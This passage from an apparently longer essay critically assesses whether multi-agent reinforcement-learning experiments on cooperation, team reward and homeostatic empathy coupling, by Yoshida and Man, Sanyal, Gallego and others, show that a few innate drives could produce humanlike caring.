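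According to the compact generator hypothesis, a short list of drives is *enough* to produce humanlike caring, so a simulation that really produced such caring from such a list would be strong evidence for it. That might be all an engineer needs, but a psychologist would still want to know whether people acquire caring that way. Even if a simulated parent came to love its child out of curiosity alone, human parents might have a brain circuit dedicated to that love, and only evidence from human brains and development could show whether they do.

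Sjölin Wirling argues in *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models* that a model can justify a claim about what is possible for a real system if the two are similar in the relevant ways. If a gridworld agent shares apples, then sharing is possible for that agent. But to conclude that caring could develop the same way in a child, we have to know which similarities matter and whether the agent has them. So even the how-possibly claim depends on the premises about larger learners and humanlike behavior.

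Showing *that* something is possible is also different from explaining *how* it is possible, and *How to Explain How-Possibly* treats this difference as crucial. Researchers may train a network that shares its apples and still be unable to explain how the sharing came from its drives. *Elucidating and embedding* (2025) distinguishes explanations that spell out a possible process from those that place the thing to be explained within a range of possibilities. Most cooperation experiments try only a few rewards, so they can at best provide the first kind of explanation. Training agents on a thousand short lists of drives, and counting how many lists lead to anything like caring, would be closer to the second. It would also test Byrnes's warning about slightly wrong lists.

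### Toy worlds and the artificial-life debate

Toy models can refute claims that something is impossible. A single agent that learns to help, however simple its world, disproves the claim that no program will help another unless a programmer spells out every helpful act. Dennett recalls Maja Mataric showing a video of robots moving around a laboratory together and remarking that they were flocking, but that this was not what they thought they were doing. Robots can evidently flock without any representation of a flock.

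A cooperation result can refute only the claims it contradicts. For example, an agent that shares apples is compatible with Yudkowsky's complexity thesis.

Researchers can also remove one mechanism from a toy model and leave everything else in place, which nobody could do to a child. Sanyal cut the link between a partner's distress and an agent's own regulation, and the agent stopped helping. This can be a severe test of a claim about the agent, because if the link had played no part in helping, the agent would probably have kept helping without it.

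Dennett gives a further reason to build things, from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. It is much easier to predict what a machine you have built will do than to work out the insides of a black box from its behavior. Building agents therefore makes it easier to find out what a given drive leads to. But the human brain is still largely a black box, so going from agents back to people still requires the harder inference, from behavior to what produces it.

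Researchers in artificial life, the field that builds programs and robots with lifelike behavior, have argued about that step for decades. Howard Pattee, a physicist who turned to theoretical biology, wrote in *The Physics of Symbols* (2001) that such simulations are often so abstract they are hard to interpret and may or may not apply to biology. In a 1989 passage that Rocha quotes, he distinguished simulations, which stand for something else, from realizations, which perform a function. He argued that a good theory takes "more than mimicry".

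Silverman and Bullock (2004), in *Empiricism in Artificial Life*, use a story from the mathematician John Casti to show how a simulation can reproduce its programmers' assumptions. After an underdog won the Super Bowl, Casti had a computer game play the match many times to see whether the team had just been lucky, and the underdog won more often than it lost. But the game's programmers may have known the real result and adjusted the program to reproduce it, in which case Casti learned about the programmers' opinions and nothing about the teams. Gridworld designers similarly choose how fast apples grow and what agents give up by cleaning. Binghamton University's (2024) version of Rocha's notes calls this circular, because the experimenter tests a theory on parts built according to that theory.

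Dennett would probably reply that building a working agent still constrains its designers. In a philosopher's thought experiment, the batteries never run out and the actors always do what the theory predicts. An agent that has to learn can fail, or may surprise its designers by learning something else. Dennett admits, however, that these tests are like tennis with a net "of variable height". Learning makes the results less circular, but the experimenter still decides how hard the test is.

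Silverman and Bullock also compare artificial light with artificial lime flavoring. Artificial light is real light, because the same physical theory covers lamps and the sun, while the flavoring may taste exactly like lime without being the real thing. Cooperation in a gridworld is more like the light, since game theory defines cooperation by payoffs and the agents meet that definition. Caring has no comparable theory, so an agent that shares its apples could be showing a simple form of caring or only something that looks like it, and we can't tell which from its score.

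## Team reward and other baselines that cooperate without caring

Cooperation only supports the compact generator hypothesis if a simpler baseline would not have cooperated too. The most obvious simpler agent has one extra number in its reward:

reward = own payoff + w × other's payoff

Here w is the weight on others. At w = 0 the agent is selfish. At w = 1 it counts both players' points equally, which is a team reward, because helping the group is then the same as helping oneself. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), the agent's reward becomes:

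| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 + w |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 3 + 3w > 5, so w has to exceed 2/3. Against a defector, it is better if 5w > 1 + w, so w has to exceed 1/4. Above 2/3, the agent does best by cooperating whatever the other does, so there is no longer a dilemma. Between 1/4 and 2/3, it does best by cooperating with a defector and defecting against a cooperator.

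Arithmetic explains this without any appeal to caring, so cooperation between two agents with w = 0.7 is almost no evidence about how human caring arose.

The same formula also describes agents that care about nobody. In Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, the weight comes from a contract. Each of n players keeps a share s of its points and divides the rest equally among the others. Villagers who log a common forest, for instance, could agree to give away part of the wood they cut. Each villager then gains less from cutting too much, and loses something when the neighbors' harvests shrink. Apart from a change of scale, this is the formula above with

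w = (1 − s) / ((n − 1) s)

In the example, two players would have to keep less than 60% each. A villager who loves the neighbors and a villager who owns a share of their woodpiles can therefore have the same reward function and cut the same trees. Willis and colleagues add that work on extra reward terms often explains the source of the extra reward only as an innate disposition of the agent. The dispute about human caring is about where that disposition comes from.

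### How much weight a dilemma needs

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, turned this kind of calculation into a general measure. They give each player its own payoff plus α times the group's total. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which an outcome that is best for the group becomes a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own action. It depends on how tempting it is to leave that outcome:

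temptation = what the deviating player gains / what the group loses

In the example, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2, while the total falls from 6 to 5. The temptation is 2, so α must be at least 2. At α = 2, the player's own points count three times (once alone and twice in the total) and the other's count twice, which gives w = 2/3 again. In general, w = α / (1 + α). Apt and Schäfer show that several other published formulas for altruism convert into theirs similarly, so differences in notation rarely matter.

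Suppose a player who cooperates loses c and gives b to each of the n − 1 others. The selfishness level is then c / (b(n − 1) − c), which corresponds to w = c / (b(n − 1)). If the player loses 1 point and gives 1 point to each of six others, a weight just above 1/6 is enough. In a public goods game, players pay into a fund that is multiplied and shared out equally. If the fund doubles the money, four players need a weight of 1/3, ten need 0.44, and no group needs more than 0.5, however large it is.

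But Apt and Schäfer find an infinite selfishness level for a version of the tragedy of the commons in which players can take any amount. When players take the amount that is best for the group, taking slightly more barely reduces the group's payoff and still benefits the taker. Any weight below 1 therefore leaves players some reason to take more.

A weight of exactly 1 always works in the dilemmas that Willis and colleagues define. Under a team reward, every player receives an equal share of the total. By their definition of a social dilemma, cooperating always raises the total, so it always raises the player's own reward too. The definition of the game therefore already implies that agents with a team reward should cooperate.

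### Estimating the weight in gridworlds

No one can write out a payoff table for seven agents over 2,000 steps, so Willis and colleagues (2025) estimated the weight by training agents. To make the start difficult, they began with selfish agents they had already trained in steadily larger groups. They then lowered the share s that each agent kept in stages, training the agents further at each stage. They defined the game's *self-interest level* as the largest s that still gave a collective return statistically as good as the best one. Each setting had five training runs.

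The table gives the average collective return around the threshold, with the shares converted to weights:

| Weight on each other agent (w) | Share kept (s) | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.75 | 0.18 | – | 4,313 |

The self-interest level is between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. An agent that keeps 29% of its points still favors itself, because six others split the rest and each counts only 0.4 times as much as the agent itself (w = 0.4). In Commons Harvest the return nearly doubles between w = 0.33 and w = 0.4, while in Clean Up it rises more gradually. The thresholds are rough, since the tested weights are far apart and the results varied a lot between runs. Agents that had only played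 alone, and so had no selfish group habits to unlearn, came to cooperate at a slightly lower weight, though more slowly.

In a recording of Clean Up made after this training, one agent has become a full-time cleaner and never eats an apple. It receives a share of the reward for every apple the others eat, so cleaning brings it the most reward, even though it looks like self-sacrifice.

The third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. Five agents can eat red mushrooms, which give 1 point to the eater, green ones, which give 2 points split among everyone, or blue ones, which give 3 points split among everyone except the eater. Sharing rewards slightly reduced the collective return. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same color grow, so an agent that eats green ones gets more shared points later, when the others eat them too. Green mushrooms are therefore the better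 choice even for a selfish agent. Selfish learners that started in the full group ate almost nothing but red, while those that started alone, with other players added one at a time, learned to eat green.

This is a problem for studies that use a selfish baseline. Selfish agents trained only in the full group would have eaten red mushrooms, and a researcher could then have credited a social drive with a change that better training also produces.

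### Common and individual reward in nine games

Guo and colleagues provide the widest comparison, because SocialJax runs the same learning algorithm in nine games at five weights. In Coins, two agents each have a color, and picking up a coin of the other's color costs the other points. Commons Harvest comes in three versions: an open map, one with two rooms that a single agent can guard, and one where guarding a room takes two agents. In Coop Mining, agents can mine iron alone or gold together. In Gift Refinement, a token becomes more valuable when an agent gives it away. In Prisoner's Dilemma Arena, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens and then play them against each other. The average returns were:

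| Game | w = 0 (individual) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | w = 1 (common) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest, open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest, closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest, partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
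| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma Arena | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |

A common reward beat an individual one in all nine games. It raised the return about fourfold in Coins, sixfold in open Commons Harvest and nearly fivefold in Gift Refinement, but by only 60 to 70% in Coop Mining, Mushrooms and Prisoner's Dilemma Arena. In Clean Up, selfish agents got nothing. So in any of these games, a researcher could add a social drive and report a large improvement over selfish agents, even though changing one number in the reward would have produced the same improvement.

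In four of the games, the return peaked at w = 0.5 rather than 1, although the difference from a common reward was small in Coop Mining and Mushrooms. In Clean Up, a weight of 0.5 gave a return of 1,780, compared with 970 for the common reward. A social drive could therefore beat team reward by 80% in Clean Up and still do no better than simply setting the weight to 0.5.

The two groups of researchers also got different results for how much weight on others agents need in Commons Harvest. Willis and colleagues' agents had fully recovered at 0.4, while Guo and colleagues' agents on the open map reached only 283 at 0.5 and kept improving up to 1. The maps and training procedures differ, and either could explain the gap. Because a threshold from one study is a poor guide to another, researchers have to find the relevant weight for their own game and learner. In Mushrooms, Guo and colleagues'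 selfish agents did much worse than agents with a weight on others, but Willis and colleagues' result makes it hard to know how much of that gap would remain if the selfish agents were better trained.

### Cooperation from a short program

Agents can also cooperate without having any reward while they play. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had language models write short Python programs to play Gathering and a ten-player version of Clean Up in which agents lose a point for cleaning. The model revised its program three times, each time after seeing how ten copies of it scored in the game. In some runs it saw only the average reward per agent, and in others it also saw measures such as the group's efficiency and equality. The model was instructed to maximize reward per agent and told that all agents would run the same code.

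In Clean Up, the best setup, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with the extra measures, collected 2.75 points per step, compared with 1.79 with the score alone. A simple program that always walked to the nearest apple collected 0.10, and a Q-learner with hand-made features scored −0.16. In Gathering, the best programs scored 4.59, compared with 1.29 for the nearest-apple program and 0.77 for the Q-learner.

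The model was working toward a team reward, even though the instruction to maximize reward per agent sounds selfish. All ten agents ran one program, and the average per agent was the group's total divided by ten. A follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), also states that when one program controls every agent, the dilemma becomes a scheduling problem. No agent can free-ride on the others unless the program makes it do so.

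The programs are useful here because people can read them. In one Clean Up program written from the score alone, only four of the ten agents ever clean, and they start when waste exceeds 15%, 20%, 40% and 45% respectively. A better program sends more cleaners as pollution rises and moves them to where the beam removes the most waste. In Gathering, the best programs assign each apple to whichever agent can reach it first, and no agent fires a beam.

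The follow-up produced something that looks even more like a moral norm. A coding agent rewrote the instructions, feedback and tools given to the program-writing model, aiming in some runs to raise the group's total and in others to raise the score of the worst-off agent. With the first goal and Gemini writing the programs, the group collected 3.20 points per step, but the worst-off agent lost 211 points over the episode because some agents always had to clean. With the second goal, the agents took turns cleaning, the group collected 3.16 points per step, and the worst-off agent gained 290 over the episode. The rule for taking turns fits in one expression, which adds the agent's number to the number of shifts so far, divides by the number of agents, and uses the remainder to decide who cleans. All four runs with the second goal included an explicit fairness mechanism, which in three of them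 was a rotation like this, while none of the four runs with the first goal included any such mechanism.

Each agent is just calculating a remainder, yet the agents share the unpleasant work almost equally, and the group is about as productive as before. Anyone watching them would probably call them fair.

If a few rules can describe good behavior in Clean Up, a short reward that leads to it has produced something that is itself short to describe. The experiment then also can't show the kind of compression the hypothesis needs, even if the agents cooperate perfectly.

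A supporter can object that the programs had a lot of help. They have access to the whole map, each agent's number and ready-made functions for finding a path. The language models that wrote them had also learned from a great deal of human text, some of it presumably about cooperation. A gridworld learner observes only the squares around it and starts with none of this. This help explains much of why the programs were so easy to find, but it matters less for their length, because pathfinding is a textbook routine and a finished program can run without the model that wrote it. The stronger objection is that a rule that works on one map may be useless on another, whereas a good learner might cope with both. Gallego calls it an open question whether strategies like the rotation would transfer to more complicated settings. But a supporter who uses this objection has to show that the trained agents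 do transfer.

### When team reward is not enough

Team reward makes cooperation the best policy, but agents still have to find that policy. Suppose seven agents with a common reward each eat about the same number of apples. Other agents then eat six out of every seven apples that reward an agent, and it has to work out which of its own actions helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A related problem is the lazy agent, which collects its share of the reward without having learned to do anything useful. Guo and colleagues think this is why a weight of 0.5 beat the common reward in Clean Up, since an agent that keeps some interest in its own apples gets a clearer signal. In Willis and colleagues' Commons Harvest, seven agents with an effective team reward together collected less than one agent had collected alone, so all seven would have been better off if six of them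 had done nothing.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied a different obstacle to cooperation, distrust. In a stag hunt, two players do best by hunting together, but one who hunts alone gets hurt, while foraging is always safe. Suppose that joint hunters get 2 each, a forager gets 1 and a lone hunter loses 2. Hunting together is already an equilibrium for selfish players, but a selfish player should hunt only if the other is at least 75% likely to hunt. A player with w = 1 also counts the other's loss from hunting alone, and should hunt if the chance is at least 37.5%. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that, in such games, a high enough weight on the other's reward in even one player makes joint hunting the only stable result of learning. In their simulations of the simple game, one prosocial learner helped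 a pair almost as much as two did.

The benefit became less reliable with more players or richer worlds. When five agents played with one another, one prosocial agent had little influence. In a small gridworld where the stag chases the nearest agent, making one agent prosocial hardly helped, because that agent still learned to run from the stag. In the weak-link game, five players choose how hard to work, and the result depends on whoever works least. Groups did badly even when all five were prosocial. A player who works harder than the rest lowers its own reward and helps nobody until the others do the same, so concern for them gives it no reason to go first.

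These results count against the claim that any weight on others automatically produces cooperation, but they don't support the inference from cooperation to caring. A new drive that succeeds where team reward fails may have solved a problem of trust or credit assignment, and whether its agents care about one another is a separate question. Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend a prosocial reward partly for selfish reasons, since someone who controls one agent in a stag hunt can earn more by making it care about its partner's score. They warn that in a true social dilemma the partner may exploit such an agent.

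Some failures of shared reward may also have a simpler cause. Gallego's Q-learner, for example, received half its own reward and half the group's average, plus a bonus for cleaning. With ten agents, any other agent's points therefore counted only about a tenth as much as the learner's own, far below the 0.4 to 0.5 that Willis and colleagues estimated for their seven-player Clean Up. Gallego attributes the failure to credit assignment, which may be right, but the low weight on others' rewards could have contributed.

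A different reply is that team reward is an unfair comparison because it uses a signal no animal has. At every step, the agent receives the exact number of points everybody else has earned. A person has to work out how a friend is doing from a face, a voice or a silence on the phone, which is Byrnes's symbol grounding problem. Team reward avoids that problem, so it cannot be a serious rival explanation of how animals come to care.

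As a baseline, team reward shows how easily any concern for others solves the task. Many proposed social drives also use the same privileged information. Yoshida and Man, for example, make a partner's bodily shortfall part of the agent's own, and if the simulation provides that shortfall as a number, team reward is a fair comparison. It is less fair to drives that start from what an agent can perceive. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) took a step in this direction by making the social feedback local, so that agents no longer needed information from the whole group. In games where agents have unequal opportunities, cooperation emerged faster than with earlier methods. If a drive built only from crude cues matched team reward with the best weight on others' true rewards, that would be a substantial result, because the agents would have had to construct a signal that team reward is given directly.

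### The comparisons a study must report

To show that a social drive did something a simpler reward would not have done, a study needs at least four comparisons, all in the same game, with the same learning algorithm and the same amount of training:

- **Selfish agents.** They show whether the task requires any concern for others. They need careful training, including a gradual start where that helps, because a selfish agent that has missed its own best strategy makes every alternative look good.
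- **Team reward.** It shows how well agents do when their interests coincide completely. If they still fail, the obstacle is probably learning or coordination.
- **A matched w.** This is a plain weight on others' rewards, as strong as the drive under study. Researchers can estimate that strength by comparing how much an agent's reward changes when its partner gains something and when it gains the same thing itself. Where this is impractical, they can try a range of weights and report the best. Without this comparison, a drive in Clean Up could beat both selfish agents and team reward merely by acting like a weight of 0.5.
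- **A rescaled own reward.** This term changes the size or timing of the agent's own reward about as much as the social drive does, but contains no information about anyone else. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, yet it can alter how fast an agent learns and how much it explores. A social term may help for that reason alone. Researchers often leave this control out, although Mohamed and colleagues (2026) included one that ignored other agents, and it scored well.

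## Agents that feel a partner's distress as their own

In several experiments, the agents have a bodily need, the most obvious candidate for a simple innate drive. They must maintain an energy level rather than score points for apples, and the researchers ask what makes one agent look after another's energy. Of all the cooperation experiments, these come closest to the compact generator hypothesis, so they are a good test of the first premise, that the designers did not already write concern for others into the reward.

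### Reward as relief from a shortfall

The method comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. An animal has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and other variables close to a set point. Keramati and Gutkin measure how far the body is from that point and define reward as the reduction in this distance:

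reward = shortfall before − shortfall after

Food is therefore rewarding to a hungry animal and punishing to one that has overeaten. A later review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), calls deviation from the set point a need, and uses "drive" only for a function of that need whose minimum is at the set point.

That function often grows faster than the need. Suppose the shortfall is the square of the missing energy, and a bite restores 0.1 units. For an agent that is 0.5 units low, the bite reduces the shortfall from 0.25 to 0.16, a reward of 0.09. For an agent that is only 0.1 units low, the reward is 0.01. The same bite is nine times as rewarding to the hungrier agent, without a separate rule that hunger makes food more rewarding.

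Keramati and Gutkin proved that if an agent discounts the future, the behavior that earns the most reward also minimizes the discounted sum of its shortfalls. Without discounting, this fails, because an agent could nearly starve to death, recover at any later time, and earn the same total reward.

This kind of reward can produce behavior that nobody explicitly wrote into it. In one experiment, animals received the same cue each day before an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that could either start such a response or do nothing, and the agents learned to do the same from a temperature shortfall and a general learning rule.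 This is a small example of what supporters of the compact generator hypothesis mean, although the agents were protecting only themselves.

### Seeing a partner's need

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, gave this kind of reward to agents that could help one another. They took their first task from experiments with capuchin monkeys, which share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it. In the simulation, one agent, the possessor, always has food and at each step either eats or passes some to its partner, which cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten consecutive steps.

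Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of possessor, with 20 training runs for each:

| Condition | Possessor sees the partner's energy | Partner's shortfall counts as its own |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes |

In the last two conditions, the possessor's shortfall was its own plus the partner's multiplied by a weight, w = 0.5. This is called homeostatic coupling.

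Possessors without coupling rarely passed food, whether or not they could see that the partner was hungry, and their episodes stayed short. With coupling, both agents usually kept their energy high, and episodes became long, up to a limit of 2,000 steps. Possessors with coupling that could not see the partner's energy passed food very often, apparently as a precaution, while those that could see it passed food mainly when the partner's energy was low.

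The result held in two harder tasks. In a corridor of five squares, the food is at one end and the partner is stuck at the other, so the possessor has to carry food across and hand it over. Energy is now continuous, and too much food is as bad as too little. Possessors that could not see the partner's energy fed it at many different energy levels, so its shortfall varied widely. In the open-field task, both agents can move, find food and share it. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can no longer move, and occasional accidents put healthy agents in this state too. Yoshida and Man show one coupled agent collecting food and bringing it to an immobile partner, which then starts moving again. Agents without coupling did not learn to help in either task.

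In the open field, an agent had little selfish reason to rescue its partner in the hope of being rescued later. Accidents had a probability of 0.0005 per step, or one every 2,000 steps on average. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Yoshida and Man used, a rescue that far in the future is worth almost nothing to the agent now.

The rule that a partner's collapse ends the episode probably did not give the possessor a selfish reason to share, because the uncoupled agents faced the same rule and still kept the food. The form of the reward helps explain why. In the first task, a possessor that always eats stays at high energy, so its shortfall never changes and its reward is zero whether or not the episode continues. It therefore loses nothing when its partner collapses. Yoshida and Man measured how long *both* agents survived, so an uncoupled possessor could look after itself perfectly and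 still get a low score. The short episodes therefore do not mean that these possessors learned badly.

### Why coupling leads to sharing

In the first task, the shortfall is the negative logarithm of how desirable a state is. Yoshida and Man set the desirability of high energy at 0.95 and of low energy at 0.05, so the shortfall is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, at high energy and −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, at low energy. Moving from low to high energy therefore reduces the shortfall by about 2.94.

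Suppose the possessor has just eaten and the partner is hungry. If the possessor eats again, it certainly stays at high energy. If it passes the food, the partner recovers, but the possessor has a 10% chance of becoming hungry. One step later, the expected shortfalls are:

| | Possessor | Partner | Total at w = 0 | Total at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Eat** | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| **Pass** | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

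Passing the food relieves w × 2.94 and risks 0.1 × 2.94, so the possessor benefits from passing once w is greater than about 0.1. If both agents are hungry, a possessor with w below 1 does better to eat first and share afterwards.

Sharing becomes even more attractive when the agent looks further ahead, because a partner that has just received food stays at high energy for about ten steps on average, whereas a possessor that becomes hungry can eat at the next step. With the discount factor of 0.99, the weight required for sharing falls to about 0.01. Yoshida and Man used a weight of 0.5, about fifty times as large, so any competent learner should have learned to share.

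The rules of this task also explain why seeing the partner's state is not enough to make the possessor help. The partner cannot reward the possessor, punish it or do anything else to it. Eating is therefore always best for a possessor that counts only its own shortfall, as Yoshida and Man point out, and information about the partner can't change that. The result applies where the other agent has no way to respond, so it doesn't show that understanding others never leads a selfish agent to help.

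Coupling has a simple relation to the weighted rewards discussed earlier. The coupled agent's shortfall is

shortfall = own shortfall + w × partner's shortfall

Since reward is the shortfall before minus the shortfall after,

reward = (own before − own after) + w × (partner before − partner after)

The first bracket is the agent's own reward, and the second is the reward that the partner gets, or would get, by the same rule. So

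reward = own reward + w × partner's reward

This is the same formula as for an agent that puts a plain weight, w, on others' rewards. This kind of homeostatic coupling is therefore partial team reward described in biological terms. The usual advice is to compare a social drive with a matched w, but that comparison is impossible here because the two agents would be identical.

The first premise therefore fails for these experiments. In an earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) call the coupling a "term in the individual's reward function" and conclude that agents need some motivation beyond their own homeostasis if they are to help. In these tasks, drives that concern only one's own body did not produce care for others. If anything, this counts against the simplest form of the compact generator hypothesis, in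 which care grows out of such drives alone.

Coupled agents can still respond to need in ways that look considerate. With squared shortfalls and w = 0.5, as in the corridor, a possessor holding one piece of food should give it away once the partner's energy deficit is roughly twice its own, if we ignore the walk. This follows from the same squaring that makes an agent's own food more rewarding when it is hungry, without any explicit rule about giving to whoever needs it more.

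Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, found a similar difference between predicting a partner and caring about it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their agents give a weight of λ to the partner's outcome and 1 − λ to their own, which corresponds to w = λ / (1 − λ). At λ = 0, learning to predict the partner produced effectively no mutual cooperation. Pairs cooperated in 20% of rounds at λ = 0.3 (w = 0.43), 53% at λ = 0.4 (w = 0.67) and 83% at λ = 0.5 (w = 1). The payoffs were the same as in the earlier calculation, and the agents began to cooperate near the threshold it gave, w = 2/3.

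Prediction did increase cooperation when the partner could respond. At λ = 0.3, agents facing tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, cooperated in 47% of rounds if they considered only the current round and in 95% if they planned two rounds ahead. Both groups had the same concern for the partner, but the agents that planned ahead could predict that the partner would return their cooperation.

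### Sanyal's controller

Sanyal rebuilt the food-sharing comparison with an agent that does not learn. The agent simulates the results of possible action sequences and picks the one with the best score, so a reader can follow every step from a partner's hunger to a decision. Its basic design comes from *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (Sanyal, 2026), which describes a single agent with simple internal variables for valence (how close its body is to the set point) and arousal (how strongly events disturb it).

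In the one-step task, the possessor starts with an energy of 0.55 and the partner with 0.20. The possessor eats the food when the coupling strength is below about 0.91 and passes it when the strength is above that. Sanyal also calls this strength λ, but here it multiplies the partner's distress directly. If the possessor eats, it ends at 0.79 and the partner at 0.19. If it passes the food, they end at 0.54 and 0.44. Either agent therefore gains 0.25 from getting the food, so an agent maximizing a plain weighted sum of the two energies would switch from eating to passing at a weight of exactly 1. In Yoshida and Man's task, passing exposed the possessor to only a small risk of hunger, so a much lower weight was enough. The thresholds depend on how much the designers made the possessor lose by helping.

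Sanyal also built a corridor with food at one end, the partner at the other and a hazard between them. The uncoupled possessor fetches the food, eats it and does nothing while the partner's energy runs down. The coupled possessor carries the food across and hands it over at step 9 of 18. It finishes with 0.605 energy, compared with 0.745 for the uncoupled possessor, but its partner finishes with 0.27 instead of 0.02.

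Coupling an agent to its partner's distress did not always make it help. When the agents used little energy, the possessor helped at every tested strength from 0.25 to 1. At medium and high metabolic loads, where the agents used more energy and gained different amounts from food, it never helped, even at a strength of 1, which gives the partner's distress full weight. The agent planned only ten steps ahead and the successful handover came at step 9, so there was little room for delay.

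Sanyal describes the agent's choices as self-directed, with no term for the partner's welfare in its score. The paper's own definitions make this hard to accept. Apart from an internal salience signal, which made no difference to the one-step choice, the score is

score = 2.0 × valence − 1.2 × arousal − 0.4 × body-budget error

and Sanyal defines the body-budget error as coupled distress, that is, own distress + λ × partner's distress. Substituting this into the last term gives

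− 0.4 × own distress − 0.4λ × partner's distress

The second part is a term for the partner's welfare, with a coefficient of 0.4λ. It has the same form as the separate welfare bonus that Sanyal says the agent lacks.

Coupling also changes the score least through the body budget. Without coupling, passing the food scored 0.400 less than eating it, but at a coupling strength of 0.95 it scored 0.077 more. Of this 0.477 change, 0.400 came through valence, 0.058 through arousal and only 0.019 through the body budget. But the partner's distress affects the score through all three, because Sanyal calculates valence and arousal from coupled distress and from errors in predicting the agent's energy, and coupled distress affects those predictions too.

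Sanyal replies that the partner's state changes the agent's internal condition before planning begins, and that this differs from adding a reward at the end. That fairly describes how the program is organized. The extra steps also mean that the partner's distress doesn't have one constant weight in the final score, so the exact identity from Yoshida and Man's agents does not hold here. Still, the first premise is about the designer's decision to make the partner's distress worsen the possessor's score, regardless of where the term sits in the program.

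The lesion results also need careful interpretation. The agent stopped helping when Sanyal cut the coupling, whereas a sham lesion changed nothing. But as Sanyal acknowledges, the coupling is this agent's only path from the partner's state to the score, so removing it had to stop the helping. A more informative lesion kept the coupling but fed it an incorrect value for the partner's energy. Helping stopped again, which suggests that the agent was responding to this partner's actual need and not just to an extra source of distress. Sanyal repeated each condition under 64 random seeds and always got the same result, but the tasks contain no chance events, so the repetitions add no evidence beyond the first run.

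Sanyal removed a possible confound from Yoshida and Man's design, in which the partner's death ended the possessor's episode. Coupled agents still help without that rule, so their sharing doesn't depend on an incentive to prolong the episode.

### Reading a partner through one's own expressions

In the experiments described so far, the simulation gave the possessor its partner's exact energy level. Even if supporters of the compact generator hypothesis concede that a designer put in the concern for others, they can still ask how an agent with an innate drive could detect what another body needs. Yoshida and Man's last experiment addresses this question and is the most interesting part of their work for the hypothesis.

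Both agents have the same fixed network, which turns an agent's internal energy state into a pattern of five numbers. This pattern serves as a facial expression that anyone can observe. The possessor has access to its own energy and expression, so it can train a second network, a decoder, to estimate energy from expression without anyone labelling the partner's states. It then applies the decoder to the partner's expression and counts half the estimated shortfall as its own. The mechanism resembles Byrnes's proposal that people judge a friend's feelings using what they have learned from their own.

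Yoshida and Man ran the decoder in the food-sharing task and the corridor, and coupled possessors learned to share in both. For the corridor they also compared trained decoders with random, untrained ones. Possessors that could observe the partner received either the raw expression or the decoded energy. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived, with 95% confidence intervals:

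| | Observation only | Coupling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained decoder, raw expression** | 356 ± 29 | 2,147 ± 558 | 2,625 ± 499 |
| **Trained decoder, decoded energy** | 342 ± 36 | – | 2,812 ± 368 |
| **Untrained decoder, raw expression** | 368 ± 31 | 1,628 ± 795 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| **Untrained decoder, decoded energy** | 295 ± 26 | – | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that starts at the set point and never receives food runs out of energy after about 333 steps, so possessors with observation alone seem to have given their partners little or nothing. Training the decoder clearly helped possessors with both observation and coupling. The benefit for those with coupling alone is uncertain because the intervals overlap so much.

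Yoshida and Man did not expect the untrained decoders to do so well, and they call for further experiments. One possible explanation is that even a random decoder's output changes with the partner's energy. If feeding the partner happens to move that output towards zero, the possessor gets a reward for feeding it, even though it cannot tell how hungry the partner is. Other random decoders would reward the wrong behavior, which would fit the wide spread of the results. If this is right, some of the sharing in the corridor needed only a signal that varied with the partner's state and could happen without any real understanding of the partner's expression.

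The trained decoder makes it more plausible that only a few things need to be innate. The genes would need to supply a way of expressing bodily states, which animals have anyway, a tendency to associate one's own expressions with one's own states, and a connection that lets another's apparent state affect one's own. They would not need to contain a description of a hungry companion. The decoder therefore helps explain how a built-in drive could come to respond to a partner's state, which a drive that receives the partner's true energy from the simulation does not.

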